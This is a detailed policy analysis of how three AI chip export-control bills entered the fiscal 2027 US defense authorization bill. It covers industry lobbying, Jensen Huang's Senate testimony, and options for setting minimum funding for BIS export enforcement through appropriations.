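| Another China measure moving forward | CFIUS reforms | Limits on investment in Chinese technology |
| Unnamed sources report the removal | Three days before the official announcement | Within a week before the text's release |

White House opposition is the most useful of these warning signs because it comes early and is usually public. A president who objects to a provision seldom needs to threaten a veto, because he only has to persuade a party leader or committee chair to remove it. The warning is stronger when the provision would reverse something the president is already doing. In both years, the administration had a sale or settlement with China that the provision would have obstructed.

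A provision that only one chamber has passed is at risk, though the limits on investment survived from that position in 2025. A stronger sign that a provision will be removed is that the other chamber has passed a milder measure on the same subject. In 2018, the purchasing restrictions in the House bill allowed negotiators to drop the penalties and still show that they had acted against ZTE. For a chip ban, the milder measure might be a reporting requirement or a certification that BIS writes for itself.

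Large majorities for the defense bill do little to protect a chip provision attached to it. The Senate passed the bills containing these provisions with 85 and 77 votes, then passed the versions without them with 87 and 77. Late objections about cost or drafting matter even when they look minor, because a negotiator who already wants to remove the provision can cite them as a neutral-sounding reason.

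Sponsors may also start talking about their next bill. When GAIN was being dropped in December 2025, supporters of chip limits were already working on the SAFE CHIPS Act. A provision is usually too late to save by the time reporters hear from people who have seen the text, but Transport Topics' source was right to be careful, because nothing is final until the negotiators publish the bill.

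## The fiscal 2027 defense bill: how three chip bills got in

The AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts entered the fiscal 2027 defense bill in a Senate package of amendments that leaders put together in July 2026. The Senate apparently never voted on the package, but the three bills were still in the text that negotiators published on 8 December. A year earlier, the GAIN AI Act had entered the defense bill the same way and passed the Senate, but negotiators removed it at the end.

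### June and July: two bills and a package of amendments

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill late on 4 June after heated debates about the war in Iran, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) says that it reported a separate bill, S. 4784, on 16 June and that the House passed H.R. 8800 on 22 July.

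The House passed the bill 216 to 212. If two supporters had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Democrats overwhelmingly opposed it because of the war. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on House Armed Services, argued that supporting anything in defense amounted to supporting a war with no end in sight.

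H.R. 8800 probably did not contain the three chip bills. Brian Mast had offered the AI OVERWATCH Act as an amendment in June, but that only asks the Rules Committee to allow a vote. Two months after the House passed its bill, Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) still described the chip bills as part of the Senate's package. The only House action it cited on the Chip Security Act was the Foreign Affairs Committee's vote in March.

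The Senate's package was the manager's amendment from Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs Senate Armed Services. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks' office, reported that multiple unnamed sources said on 15 July that the amendment would include all three bills. Banks and Elizabeth Warren had led the senators pushing for their inclusion. The item also reported that the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on the most advanced chips had been cut from two years to 18 months on its way into the package, so the sponsors had given some ground before the chipmakers' autumn campaign began.

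The item described the bills' inclusion as a sign of broad support among senior senators. That is a fair reading, because leaders rarely put a provision in such a package if it could cause the rest to fail. But a manager's amendment has no legal force until the Senate adopts it, and on 14 July Democrats blocked the Senate from opening debate on the defense bill, citing the Iran war and the bill's cost. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, was among the strongest supporters of the chip bills, so the vote is not evidence of opposition to chip limits.

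The Senate does not seem to have passed S. 4784 later either. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes the final text as a product of the bill it reported in June and the one the House passed in July, and it mentions no Senate vote. If H.R. 8800 lacked the chip bills, neither chamber had passed them in any form before negotiators wrote them into the final text. By contrast, at least one chamber had passed the GAIN AI Act in some form in 2025.

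Although the Senate had not voted on the manager's amendment, lobbyists treated it as part of the negotiations. In October the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wrote to the four leaders of the Armed Services committees about reconciling the two bills. Its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) endorses language on organized retail crime from the manager's amendment. The Chamber had no reason to do that unless it expected the negotiators to work from the manager's amendment, as they had in 2024.

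### The lobbying of autumn 2026

With the defense bill delayed until after the November elections, opponents of the chip provisions had more than four months to get them removed. On 3 September, a group of trade associations led by the Information Technology Industry Council wrote to congressional leaders, asking them to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill and criticizing the MATCH Act, Roll Call reported. The council's members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google. Roll Call, citing Axios, named Anthropic as a notable exception to the industry's opposition.

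The associations argued that even "the impression" of deeper government control would hurt American technology companies, because foreign buyers would stop trusting their products. The objection applies even if location tracking works perfectly, but it is hard to test. Nvidia later weakened it by announcing its own tracking requirement for foreign cloud customers, who would then face monitoring with or without the act. The associations could still reply that a foreign government will mind a tracking rule imposed by the US government more than one in a supplier's contract.

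The associations said the MATCH Act would undermine American diplomacy. The Dutch government also objected to the bill, on behalf of ASML.

Nvidia and AMD also stepped up their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce Department officials, according to a Politico report of 29 September relayed in Mills (2026), *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. They wanted the administration to persuade lawmakers to remove or soften the chip provisions, chiefly the AI OVERWATCH Act. Nvidia had used this approach successfully against the GAIN AI Act in 2025. On the day of the report, Huang was expected at the White House for a meeting on AI with President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who would later decide when the defense bill got a vote. It isn't known whether Huang raised the bill there.

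The companies made the familiar argument that broad restrictions would speed up China's effort to build its own chips. Mills cites a projection by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from about 40 percent in 2025 to about 8 percent by the end of 2026, while Huawei's would rise to about 50 percent. The projection only partly supports the companies' argument, because Nvidia's share would fall in a year when Washington was approving H200 sales.

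Nvidia had little current revenue to lose from the ban, since BIS already refused to license Blackwell chips for China. The act would still permit H200 sales to China after certification, but these made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter, though they grew later in the year. However, the ban would remove the chance that Trump might allow Blackwell sales too. That chance could be worth a great deal, since Nvidia had already won reversals on the H20 and the H200.

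CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, led the company's $10 million lobbying campaign and spoke with government officials several times a day, among them Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The campaign was for chip sales to China in general, so the $10 million doesn't measure what Nvidia spent on the defense bill.

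The Chamber put other issues ahead of chips in its October letter. None of the provisions it highlights for support, on subjects from cybersecurity to the Export-Import Bank, concerns chip exports. Its objections begin with limits on stock buybacks by defense contractors and the Pentagon's rights to contractors' technical data.

Supporters of the bills campaigned in public during the same weeks. On 23 September, during Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to press Republicans for votes on the legislation. Warren said Congress should set AI export policy by law, and that talks between the administration and China, with technology executives taking part, were no substitute. She had a practical reason to worry about the visit, because no statute would have stopped Trump from offering Xi looser chip rules as part of a wider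 bargain.

White House spokesman Kush Desai responded that the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history" and accused Democrats of ignoring the Biden administration's failures. He did not say whether Trump wanted the chip bills included in the defense bill.

The chipmakers did not get the provisions removed, and it is hard to tell how much their campaign changed them. The AI OVERWATCH Act, their main target, seems to have changed little over the autumn, judging by Banks's summaries in July and December. Companies gained more from the softer servicing rules in the MATCH Act and from a Chip Security Act that they might satisfy by counting inventory. But sponsors had been loosening those two bills since the spring, so the autumn campaign did not cause all of the changes.

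### Scott's approval and the hearing of 3 December

Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed by the start of December to put the three bills in the final text. They still needed the consent of Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, who gave it on Thursday, 3 December. The Business Times reports that he led a public hearing later that day, at which Huang testified.

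Exactly a year earlier, on 3 December 2025, Huang met the committee's Republicans behind closed doors and saw Trump separately, according to Fortune (2025). The GAIN AI Act was removed from the defense bill that week. In June 2026 Huang declined an invitation to testify at a public hearing on AI. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained about his refusal in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026).

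Huang's position was much weaker by December. US prosecutors were examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia products, took part in smuggling them to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Shepardson and Freifeld report that Huang had also had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence, an accusation China denies. Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information. The investigation and the relationship gave members of both parties a reason to doubt Nvidia, the company that had argued hardest against new controls.

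Huang acknowledged that Nvidia-powered computers had been smuggled, which conceded part of the case for tracking chips, but he maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In his prepared statement, he denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). If that is true, it helps the argument for the Chip Security Act, because a company that can unknowingly sell chips to buyers who divert them cannot rely on checking its customers before the sale.

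Scott told the hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Taken literally, his words went further than the bills he had just approved, which would still let BIS license H200s for Chinese buyers. Warren turned the questioning toward the executive branch, asking how Huang had put profits ahead of national security and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

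The committee also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. His department approved the H200 licenses and would write most of the rules and certifications that the three bills require.

The Business Times says criticism of Huang and doubts about Nvidia's compliance "propelled lawmakers to back the package". This is only partly convincing, because Huang's testimony came too late to have caused three of the decisions behind it. The bills had been in the Senate's package since July, leaders had already agreed to keep them, and Scott gave his approval before Huang answered a question in public.

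The wider inquiry could still have influenced Scott. Two days before the Senate hearing, House members had questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours, and Scott would have known what his own hearing would cover. The hearing also made it harder to remove the bills at the last minute. Any leader who dropped them between 3 and 8 December would have been siding with Nvidia in the same week that senators of both parties were accusing the company of putting the country at risk.

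### The text of 8 December and the remaining votes

Wicker and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on Senate Armed Services, released the negotiated text on 8 December. Along with the chip provisions, the bill includes the annual authorization acts for the State Department and the intelligence agencies, a water projects act and a forestry act, according to the US House of Representatives' table of contents.

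The text was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to both chambers for final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary that draws on the South China Morning Post. Shepardson and Freifeld wrote that the House could vote that week. As of 9 December, there were no reports that either chamber had voted or that the White House had taken a position on the chip provisions, which were not yet law.

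The defense bill also includes a ban on Chinese vehicles until at least 2042. The House planned a separate vote on that ban for 9 December, so the ban would still have its own bill moving through Congress if the defense bill failed. No separate vote was reported for the chip measures, so they depended on the defense bill passing.

A dispute over a voting bill could also affect whether the president signs the defense bill. In July the House adopted a rule to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification requirements, to H.R. 8800 before sending H.R. 8800 to the Senate. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until the voting bill reached him, Lee reports, and Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes to pass it. The negotiators wrote their agreement as a new House bill, and none of its nine divisions is named after the SAVE America Act.

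If Trump withheld his signature for that reason, the defense bill could still become law. A bill that the president neither signs nor vetoes becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented him from returning it. If the bill reached Trump by 22 December, the ten days would end by 2 January, the day before this Congress ends, and the bill would become law unless Congress had already adjourned. If it reached him later, he could block it by not signing it, and the sponsors would have to start again in the new Congress.

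### Why 2026 went differently from 2025

| | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| House committee approval | None reported | Foreign Affairs approved all three between January and April |
| Place in the Senate's bill | In the manager's amendment, which the Senate adopted | In the manager's amendment, with no reported vote |
| Banking chairman's consent | Not publicly known | Given on 3 December |
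| White House position | Lobbied against it from September | No public position reported |
| Industry position | Nvidia and the chip industry's association opposed; Microsoft and Amazon in favor | Nvidia, AMD and major technology associations opposed; Anthropic an exception |
| Outside events | Trump was about to allow H200 sales | Smuggling cases, disclosure of H200 approvals, inquiries into Huang |

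Industry's position does not explain the change. The GAIN AI Act had the support of two large chip buyers. The 2026 bills got into the defense bill even though they offered American buyers much less and faced industry opposition at least as broad.

The Huang affair did not get the bills into the Senate's package, since they were already there in July, more than four months before the hearing. But it may have helped keep them there. Sponsors got chip bills into the manager's amendment in both years, yet negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act after it had been in the Senate's package for about three months. The 2026 bills survived the final negotiations, which coincided with the worst weeks of Nvidia's relations with Congress.

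The White House's silence is a more plausible explanation. The administration had taken no public position on the chip bills when they entered the package in July 2026, and its spokesman was still avoiding the subject more than two months later. Officials may have objected in private, but the party leaders and committee chairs who had to agree to the text were not under the public pressure they had faced a year earlier.

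The Huang affair probably does not fully explain that silence, which began well before the December hearing. The administration also had not turned against Huang. According to Mollman and Feldman, Trump called him twice while he was briefly out of his job as Nvidia's chief executive, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his return. Fear of being seen to help Nvidia may have kept the White House quiet in December, but it does not easily explain the silence in July.

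The contents of the bills probably account for more of it. The GAIN AI Act would have obstructed H200 sales just as Trump was preparing to allow them, while the 2026 package left those sales possible and banned chips that BIS already refused to license. The administration had even given technical help on two of the 2026 bills. It had less to lose from this package, so it had less reason to use its influence to remove the bills. The sponsors may have succeeded partly because they asked for less, and the White House's position is therefore hard to treat as a separate cause from the bills' contents.

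The House Foreign Affairs Committee's support helped the bills and did not depend on the Huang affair, since the committee had approved all three by April. Its chairman, Mast, had written one of them and praised the others, so the negotiators did not have to worry that he would object to protect his committee's jurisdiction. His support also made up for the fact that H.R. 8800 probably had no chip provisions. But his support cannot have been enough by itself, because Scott could still have said no.

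Democrats also had more bargaining power than in 2025. The House had passed its first version of the bill by four votes, down from 35 the year before, and Senate Democrats had shown in July that they could block the bill. Republican leaders needed Democratic votes in the Senate and probably wanted a wider margin in the House. Keeping provisions that Schumer and Warren had campaigned for was an easy way to seek Democratic votes, since many Republicans wanted the provisions too. No participant has described such a bargain, so this is an inference from the vote counts.

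Knowing when House and Senate leaders agreed to include the bills would help distinguish between these explanations. If they agreed before the Huang affair became public, the bills' contents, the committee votes and the Democrats' leverage were enough to persuade everyone but Scott. If they agreed in the last days of November, the affair could have influenced all of them. Faisal says only that they had "already agreed" by 3 December.

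## Setting minimum funding for export control enforcement

The chip provisions in the December defense text would give BIS a lot of new work, from certifying sales to writing rules for tracking chips. One official can refuse a license for a Blackwell chip, but finding the ones that smugglers move through shell companies takes agents, analysts and inspectors abroad. BIS has 25 export control officers abroad, according to *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, and they check exports of every kind. An administration that cannot legally loosen a control can get much the same result by not funding its enforcement.

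The defense bill probably doesn't cover that cost. According to its title, the bill authorizes money for the military, military construction and the Energy Department's defense work, and none of the nine divisions in the House text is for the Commerce Department. A sum for BIS could still be in the "Other Matters" division, but neither Banks's summary of the AI OVERWATCH Act nor press accounts of the package mention one. Either way, the money has to come from the annual Commerce-Justice-Science spending bill.

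### Four kinds of funding provision

| Provision | Typical wording | Effect on BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized amount | "There is authorized to be appropriated ..." | None until Congress appropriates the money |
| Lump-sum appropriation | "For necessary expenses ..." and a total | BIS may spend up to the total and decides how to divide it |
| Funding floor | "Not less than" a sum "shall be for" a purpose | BIS must reserve at least that sum for the purpose |
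| Rider | "None of the funds ... may be used to ..." | BIS may not spend money on the named act |

Appropriators can ignore an authorized amount. A lump-sum appropriation caps what an agency may spend, but BIS could put nearly all of the money into licensing or tariff work and still obey the law. To make BIS spend a minimum amount on enforcement, Congress has to specify that amount in the appropriation.

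A rider can come closer to what the chip bills do. House rules generally keep new policy out of spending bills but let members forbid a use of the money, so riders usually take the negative form shown in the table. In May 2026 Pete Aguilar, a California Democrat, tried to amend the bill that funds BIS to bar spending on a federal prison on Alcatraz Island. The committee rejected his amendment 27 to 31, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Full Committee Votes* (2026). A member could similarly offer a rider forbidding the use of funds to license exports to China of any chip above a stated TPP. BIS pays its licensing officers from this bill, so they could not lawfully work on such a license, and the export would stay illegal without one.

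Congress has stopped a licensing program this way before. Since 1992 it has barred the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) from spending money on applications from people with felony convictions who want their gun rights back. The program remained in law, but ATF could not act on the applications, and in 2002 the Supreme Court held that an applicant could not get a court to decide instead. The spending ban named only ATF, so in 2025 the Justice Department took over the program and began granting applications itself.

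A chip rider would need to avoid several weaknesses of this kind:

- BIS could abolish the license requirement instead of granting licenses, so the rider would also have to forbid spending on a rule that removes or weakens it.
- Some BIS money never expires. A rider on funds "made available by this Act" would let BIS pay licensing officers with money left over from earlier acts, which is why drafters sometimes write "this or any other Act".
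- Other departments could take over the work, as the Treasury Department and the National Security Council did in writing the November 2026 rule on remote access.

Riders also expire with the spending act that contains them, although stopgap budgets usually carry them forward. Congress would have to renew a chip rider every year, whereas the ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act would last at least 18 months without another vote. But Congress has renewed some riders for decades. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026) includes a promise to keep "all legacy firearms riders" and lists others on abortion and diversity programs, but none on chip exports.

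Two sponsors of earlier measures are well placed to propose a funding minimum. John Moolenaar, who offered the House version of GAIN, sits on the House Appropriations Committee. Chris Van Hollen, who wrote the ZTE amendment in 2018, is the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that drafts the BIS budget.

### Why committee instructions do not bind

Appropriators put many of their instructions in the report or explanatory statement they publish with each spending bill. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, for instance, the Senate Appropriations Committee "directs" congressional auditors to keep reviewing large NASA projects. In its statement for another bill, *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act, 2026*, the committee tells agencies that the instructions in the statement and in an earlier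 House report "should be complied with".

None of this is law by itself, because Congress votes on the bill, not the statement. *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) concerned a program for disabled Native American children that the Indian Health Service had funded from a lump-sum appropriation and then closed. Committee reports had discussed the program for years, but no statute reserved money for it. The Supreme Court held unanimously that courts could not review how the service divided its lump sum and that the committee reports did not legally restrict its choice.

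Section 4 of the fiscal 2026 spending act gives the explanatory statement the same effect "as if it were a joint explanatory statement of a committee of conference" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations*, 2026). A conference committee's statement isn't law either, so Section 4 doesn't make the explanatory statement binding.

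Congress can make part of a statement binding by referring to it in the bill. The same act gives the Economic Development Administration, another Commerce agency, $400 million that "shall be for the purposes and in the amounts specified" in a table in the statement, so the agency must follow that table. The BIS paragraph has no such reference.

Agencies still follow most committee instructions, because the same committees write their next budget. They are most likely to ignore an instruction when it conflicts with what the president wants. In July 2025 Senate appropriators agreed to "urge" BIS to pay rewards to people who report illegal exports of AI chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). The paragraph in the fiscal 2026 act that lets BIS compensate informers under ECRA does not require it to pay anyone.

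### The BIS account has no floor

The BIS paragraph of the fiscal 2026 act sets no minimum for export enforcement, including chip enforcement. It provides $235,000,000 for the agency's "export administration and national security activities", of which $94,000,000 "shall remain available until expended". BIS can spend that $94,000,000 on anything the paragraph covers, with no deadline. The only limit tied to a particular use is a $13,500 ceiling on official representation, meaning receptions and similar hospitality.

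The paragraph just above it does set a floor. It requires the International Trade Administration to spend "not less than $16,400,000" on enforcing duties against Chinese goods that are subsidized or sold at unfairly low prices. This is under 3 percent of the agency's $582 million, but the floor protects that spending when the budget shrinks. The House Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), a subcommittee draft from April, would cut the agency to $440 million for fiscal 2027 and keep the $16.4 million floor, so managers would have to find the savings elsewhere.

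The House draft sets no funding floor for BIS, and neither do the Senate Appropriations Committee's two bills, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2025) for fiscal 2026 and *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) for fiscal 2027. All three repeat the $16.4 million trade floor word for word. So appropriators in both chambers already have the wording one paragraph away, but they haven't used it for export controls. They also haven't raised the trade floor between the two years, so inflation slowly reduces its real value.

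BIS particularly needs a funding floor for enforcement because enforcement shares an account with a fast-growing tariff program. BIS runs investigations under Section 232, the law that lets a president impose tariffs on national security grounds. It has opened a record 12 since January 2025, according to Sheppard Mullin, on goods from lumber to drones. If the White House wanted faster tariff investigations, BIS could move staff from chip enforcement without violating any condition in its appropriations paragraph.

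### From $191 million to $450 million

Congress has been generous to BIS compared with most of the Commerce Department, though the administration asked for more than it got.

| Fiscal year | Requested | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | | | $191 million |
| 2026 | $303 million | $303 million | $211 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | $450 million | $414.2 million | None reported by 9 December 2026 |

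In March 2025, the administration cut $20 million from BIS as part of a broader reduction in national security programs, leaving $171 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*. Two months later, the administration requested $303 million, which was $112 million (59 percent) more than Congress had enacted for 2025 and $132 million (77 percent) more than BIS had left after the cut.

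All of the $112 million was for enforcement and technical staff. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security requested $106 million and 226 positions for agents at home and control officers abroad, plus $6 million and 19 positions for engineers. The House bill provided the full amount. Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* reported that the Senate committee approved an increase of only $20 million.

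The final act raised BIS's funding from $191 million in 2025 to $235 million. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY26 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* puts the increase at $44 million, which is 39 percent of the increase requested. The agents and officers in the request would cost about $469,000 each, presumably including equipment and the cost of living abroad. At that rate, $44 million would pay for 94 of the 226, and only if BIS spent none of it on pay raises, rent or tariffs.

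For fiscal 2027 BIS asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), a trade law firm, lists the additions:

- 290 export enforcement agents in the United States
- 57 people to generate leads and support prosecutions
- 38 engineers
- 40 control officers abroad
- 40 people for the Section 232 program, at a cost of $20 million

Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* puts the cost of the 290 agents and 23 support specialists at nearly $152 million. Sheppard Mullin says that sum also covers the additional officers abroad, so the cost per agent is uncertain. Either way, enforcement makes up most of the increase.

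The House Appropriations Committee approved the full request in May. Its *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* lists an increase of $215 million, which is 91.5 percent of the 2026 level. The Senate draft of 12 November provides $414,189,000, an increase of 76 percent. In 2026 the two chambers' bills were $92 million apart, and the final figure was much closer to the Senate's. The gap is now under $36 million, and any compromise between the two bills would add at least $179 million.

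### The case for more money, and the complaint about how BIS would use it

The Justice Department has brought cases involving billions of dollars' worth of AI chips smuggled into China. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cited these cases in an April letter urging appropriators to approve the full request. ARI argued that BIS needs more officers on the ground and modern computer systems because smugglers often work through countries with weak enforcement. It also argued that AI has added to BIS's workload, since the agency now has to write new kinds of controls and keep up with a fast-changing technology.

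Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators the same month that the agents would pay for themselves in fines. Sheppard Mullin quotes him as saying that an agent brings in "between 3 and 10 times" the agent's cost every year. At the low end, $152 million in new staff would have to bring in about $456 million in additional fines a year. BIS imposed a little over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, already a record pace, or about $476 million over a full year. BIS would therefore have to roughly double that pace to meet Lutnick's lowest estimate. That is possible, but annual totals can vary widely because of a few large settlements.

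Fines are also a poor measure of whether chip controls work. The best targets for a large penalty are established companies with money and a reputation to protect. A shell company that buys servers in Malaysia, ships them to Shenzhen and disappears will probably never pay anything. An agency that had to justify its budget by the fines it collected would have a reason to pursue established companies and neglect shell companies.

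Sheppard Mullin, which advises exporters, complains that the request is almost entirely about enforcement, with nothing about the backlog of license applications or better guidance for businesses. The firm also cites reports that BIS held up licenses internally in 2025 and told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. If those reports are right, some of the delay was a policy choice that more money wouldn't fix.

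The complaint is slightly overstated. Sheppard Mullin describes the 38 engineers as expert witnesses for criminal trials, but according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg they would also make license determinations. Still, 38 engineers are few beside 290 agents, and Sheppard Mullin's point matters to people who want tighter controls as well as to exporters. Agents catch illegal exports, so more agents would not have stopped the sale of the nearly 900,000 chips that BIS approved for Chinese companies in 2026. The officials reviewing the applications could have questioned those sales. The AI OVERWATCH Act would also require these officials to support each certification with written analysis, which is more likely to be superficial if their office is overworked.

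### Whether BIS could live on fees

Some agencies avoid part of this competition for money by charging the people who use them. The Patent and Trademark Office expected to cover its entire $4.956 billion budget for fiscal 2026 from fees, and the International Trade Administration may keep $20 million of the fees it collects. BIS cannot charge exporters for licenses, because ECRA forbids fees for submitting, processing or considering an application. BIS's paragraph in the spending act lets it keep payments for "materials or services", which could include training seminar fees, but that provision would not override the ban.

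Fines don't directly fund BIS either. Agencies must normally hand money they receive to the Treasury unless a statute lets them keep it, and the BIS paragraph has no such exception for penalties. Even if Lutnick is right about the money agents bring in, Congress would still have to appropriate their salaries.

Congress wrote the fee ban and could repeal it. An application fee would make exporters pay for the review of their own sales. But if BIS refused more licenses, fewer companies would expect to get one, so fewer would apply and the agency's fee income would fall. Funding BIS from the 25 percent payment on H200 sales would be worse, because officials who depended on that income would have a strong reason to keep approving sales to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in a single quarter, and 25 percent of that is $600 million, more than BIS requested for all of fiscal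 2027.

### How a floor can fail

A funding minimum limits how an agency can divide its money, but it doesn't guarantee that the agency receives the money. When the administration cut $20 million from BIS in 2025, a minimum for enforcement could have forced BIS to cut other activities instead, but it would not have prevented the cut.

Withholding can also cause money to expire. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel an appropriation must ask Congress, and he may hold the money for up to 45 days of session while members decide. If he asks near the end of the fiscal year, the money can expire before the 45 days are over. In August 2025 President Trump made such a late request for about $4.9 billion in foreign aid, and the Supreme Court then let the administration keep about $4 billion of it frozen while a lawsuit continued. The $94 million that BIS may keep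 until it is spent cannot expire this way, but BIS also has no deadline to use it.

Late budgets are a less dramatic but more regular problem. Fiscal 2026 began on 1 October 2025 with a 43-day shutdown, and a stopgap then funded BIS and other agencies until 30 January, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026). The House passed the full-year act 397 to 28, the Senate passed it 82 to 15, and Trump signed it on 23 January, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. BIS could not count on its increase until nearly four months into the fiscal year.

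Fiscal 2027 also started under a stopgap, since Senate appropriators were still working from a draft in mid-November. A stopgap normally holds an agency to its previous rate of spending and forbids new projects. For BIS, that means about $20 million a month, compared with roughly $35 million under the Senate bill. A funding minimum from the previous year's act usually continues under a stopgap, but a new or higher one has no effect until the full-year act passes.

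BIS can also have enough money but too few people. A position only gives BIS permission to hire someone, and federal agents need background checks and training before they can work a case. If BIS had trouble recruiting, it could meet a minimum set only in dollars by buying software and vehicles. Those purchases may be useful, but BIS would still need people to inspect data centers in places like Kuala Lumpur.

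### What a chip enforcement floor would contain

In plain words, a floor that dealt with these problems might read as follows:

- BIS must spend at least a stated sum on preventing, investigating and prosecuting illegal exports, and a stated part of that sum on advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools.
- Tariff investigations and general overhead do not count toward either sum.
- BIS must also spend a stated minimum on engineers and licensing officers who review chip applications.
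- BIS may not move the reserved money to another purpose, even if it notifies the committees.
- The money remains available for two years, so that a late budget does not force BIS to rush its spending or lose it.
- Every quarter BIS tells Congress how much it has spent, how many posts it has filled and how many inspections it has made abroad.

The dollar amounts would be the most important part of the draft. If BIS already spent $150 million a year on enforcement, a minimum of $150 million would not increase spending. To secure an increase, Congress would have to set the minimum at what BIS spent on enforcement in fiscal 2026 plus the amount it wants to add.

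Defining what the money must be spent on is harder. The same agent may investigate both chip smuggling and shipments of drone parts to Iran, so auditors would struggle to check a minimum for chips alone, and BIS could label shared costs as chip work to meet it. A minimum for all export enforcement would be much easier to verify, but BIS could meet it without opening any chip cases. The draft therefore sets both, and the quarterly counts of inspections would give appropriators some way to check whether BIS spent the chip money on chip enforcement.

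## Judging a bill's chances from its cosponsors, votes and opponents

Most bills fail, whatever they contain. In each of the last two complete Congresses, members introduced more than 15,000 bills, and only about 2 percent became law under their own number. Others became law inside larger bills, and the chip bills may too. Cosponsor lists, committee votes, endorsements and polls offer early evidence of which bills will become law, but some are much better evidence than others.

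### What research says about cosponsors

A cosponsor is a member who formally adds their name to a colleague's bill. Signing takes little effort, and members do it often. According to Chicago Booth's *Big Bank Profits Can Spell Big Risks Ahead*, the average House member cosponsored 185 House bills in the 1997 to 1999 Congress and 270 in the 2007 to 2009 Congress. The article describes a model by the economists Canen and Trebbi in which a bill's chances improve when it has more cosponsors, and when those cosponsors and the colleagues they work with are more influential.

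Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2022), in *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*, tested whether bipartisan support helps members of Congress advance their bills. They used all the public bills that members introduced from 1973 to 2016 and gave each member a legislative effectiveness score for each two-year Congress. The score averages 1.0 and rises as the member's bills get closer to becoming law. They also calculated the share of cosponsors on each member's bills who came from the other party. They compared the same member across different Congresses, which let them rule out the explanation that some people are simply better legislators.

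Members whose share of cosponsors from the other party was 19 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher scored higher by about 8 percent of the average score in the House and 6 percent in the Senate. The average number of cosponsors made no clear difference. The benefit of bipartisan support peaked when cosponsors were split about evenly between the parties.

Chairing a committee is associated with a larger increase in a member's score than attracting cosponsors from the other party. For House members in the majority party, the estimates imply that raising the other party's share of cosponsors from none to half is associated with a score 0.56 higher, and being a committee chair with a score 2.4 higher. In the Senate the figures are 0.54 and 0.79, so bipartisan support matters more there relative to being a chair. Chairs do well partly because they decide which bills get a markup,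 including their own.

These results describe a member's whole record, so they do not prove that adding three Democrats to a particular Republican bill would help it pass. A member who writes milder bills may attract more support from the other party and also pass more of them. Bills also pick up cosponsors as they advance, so a long list can be a result of success. The main score does not count provisions that become law as part of a larger bill, which is how sponsors are trying to pass the chip bills. The researchers also checked their findings against a measure that does count them.

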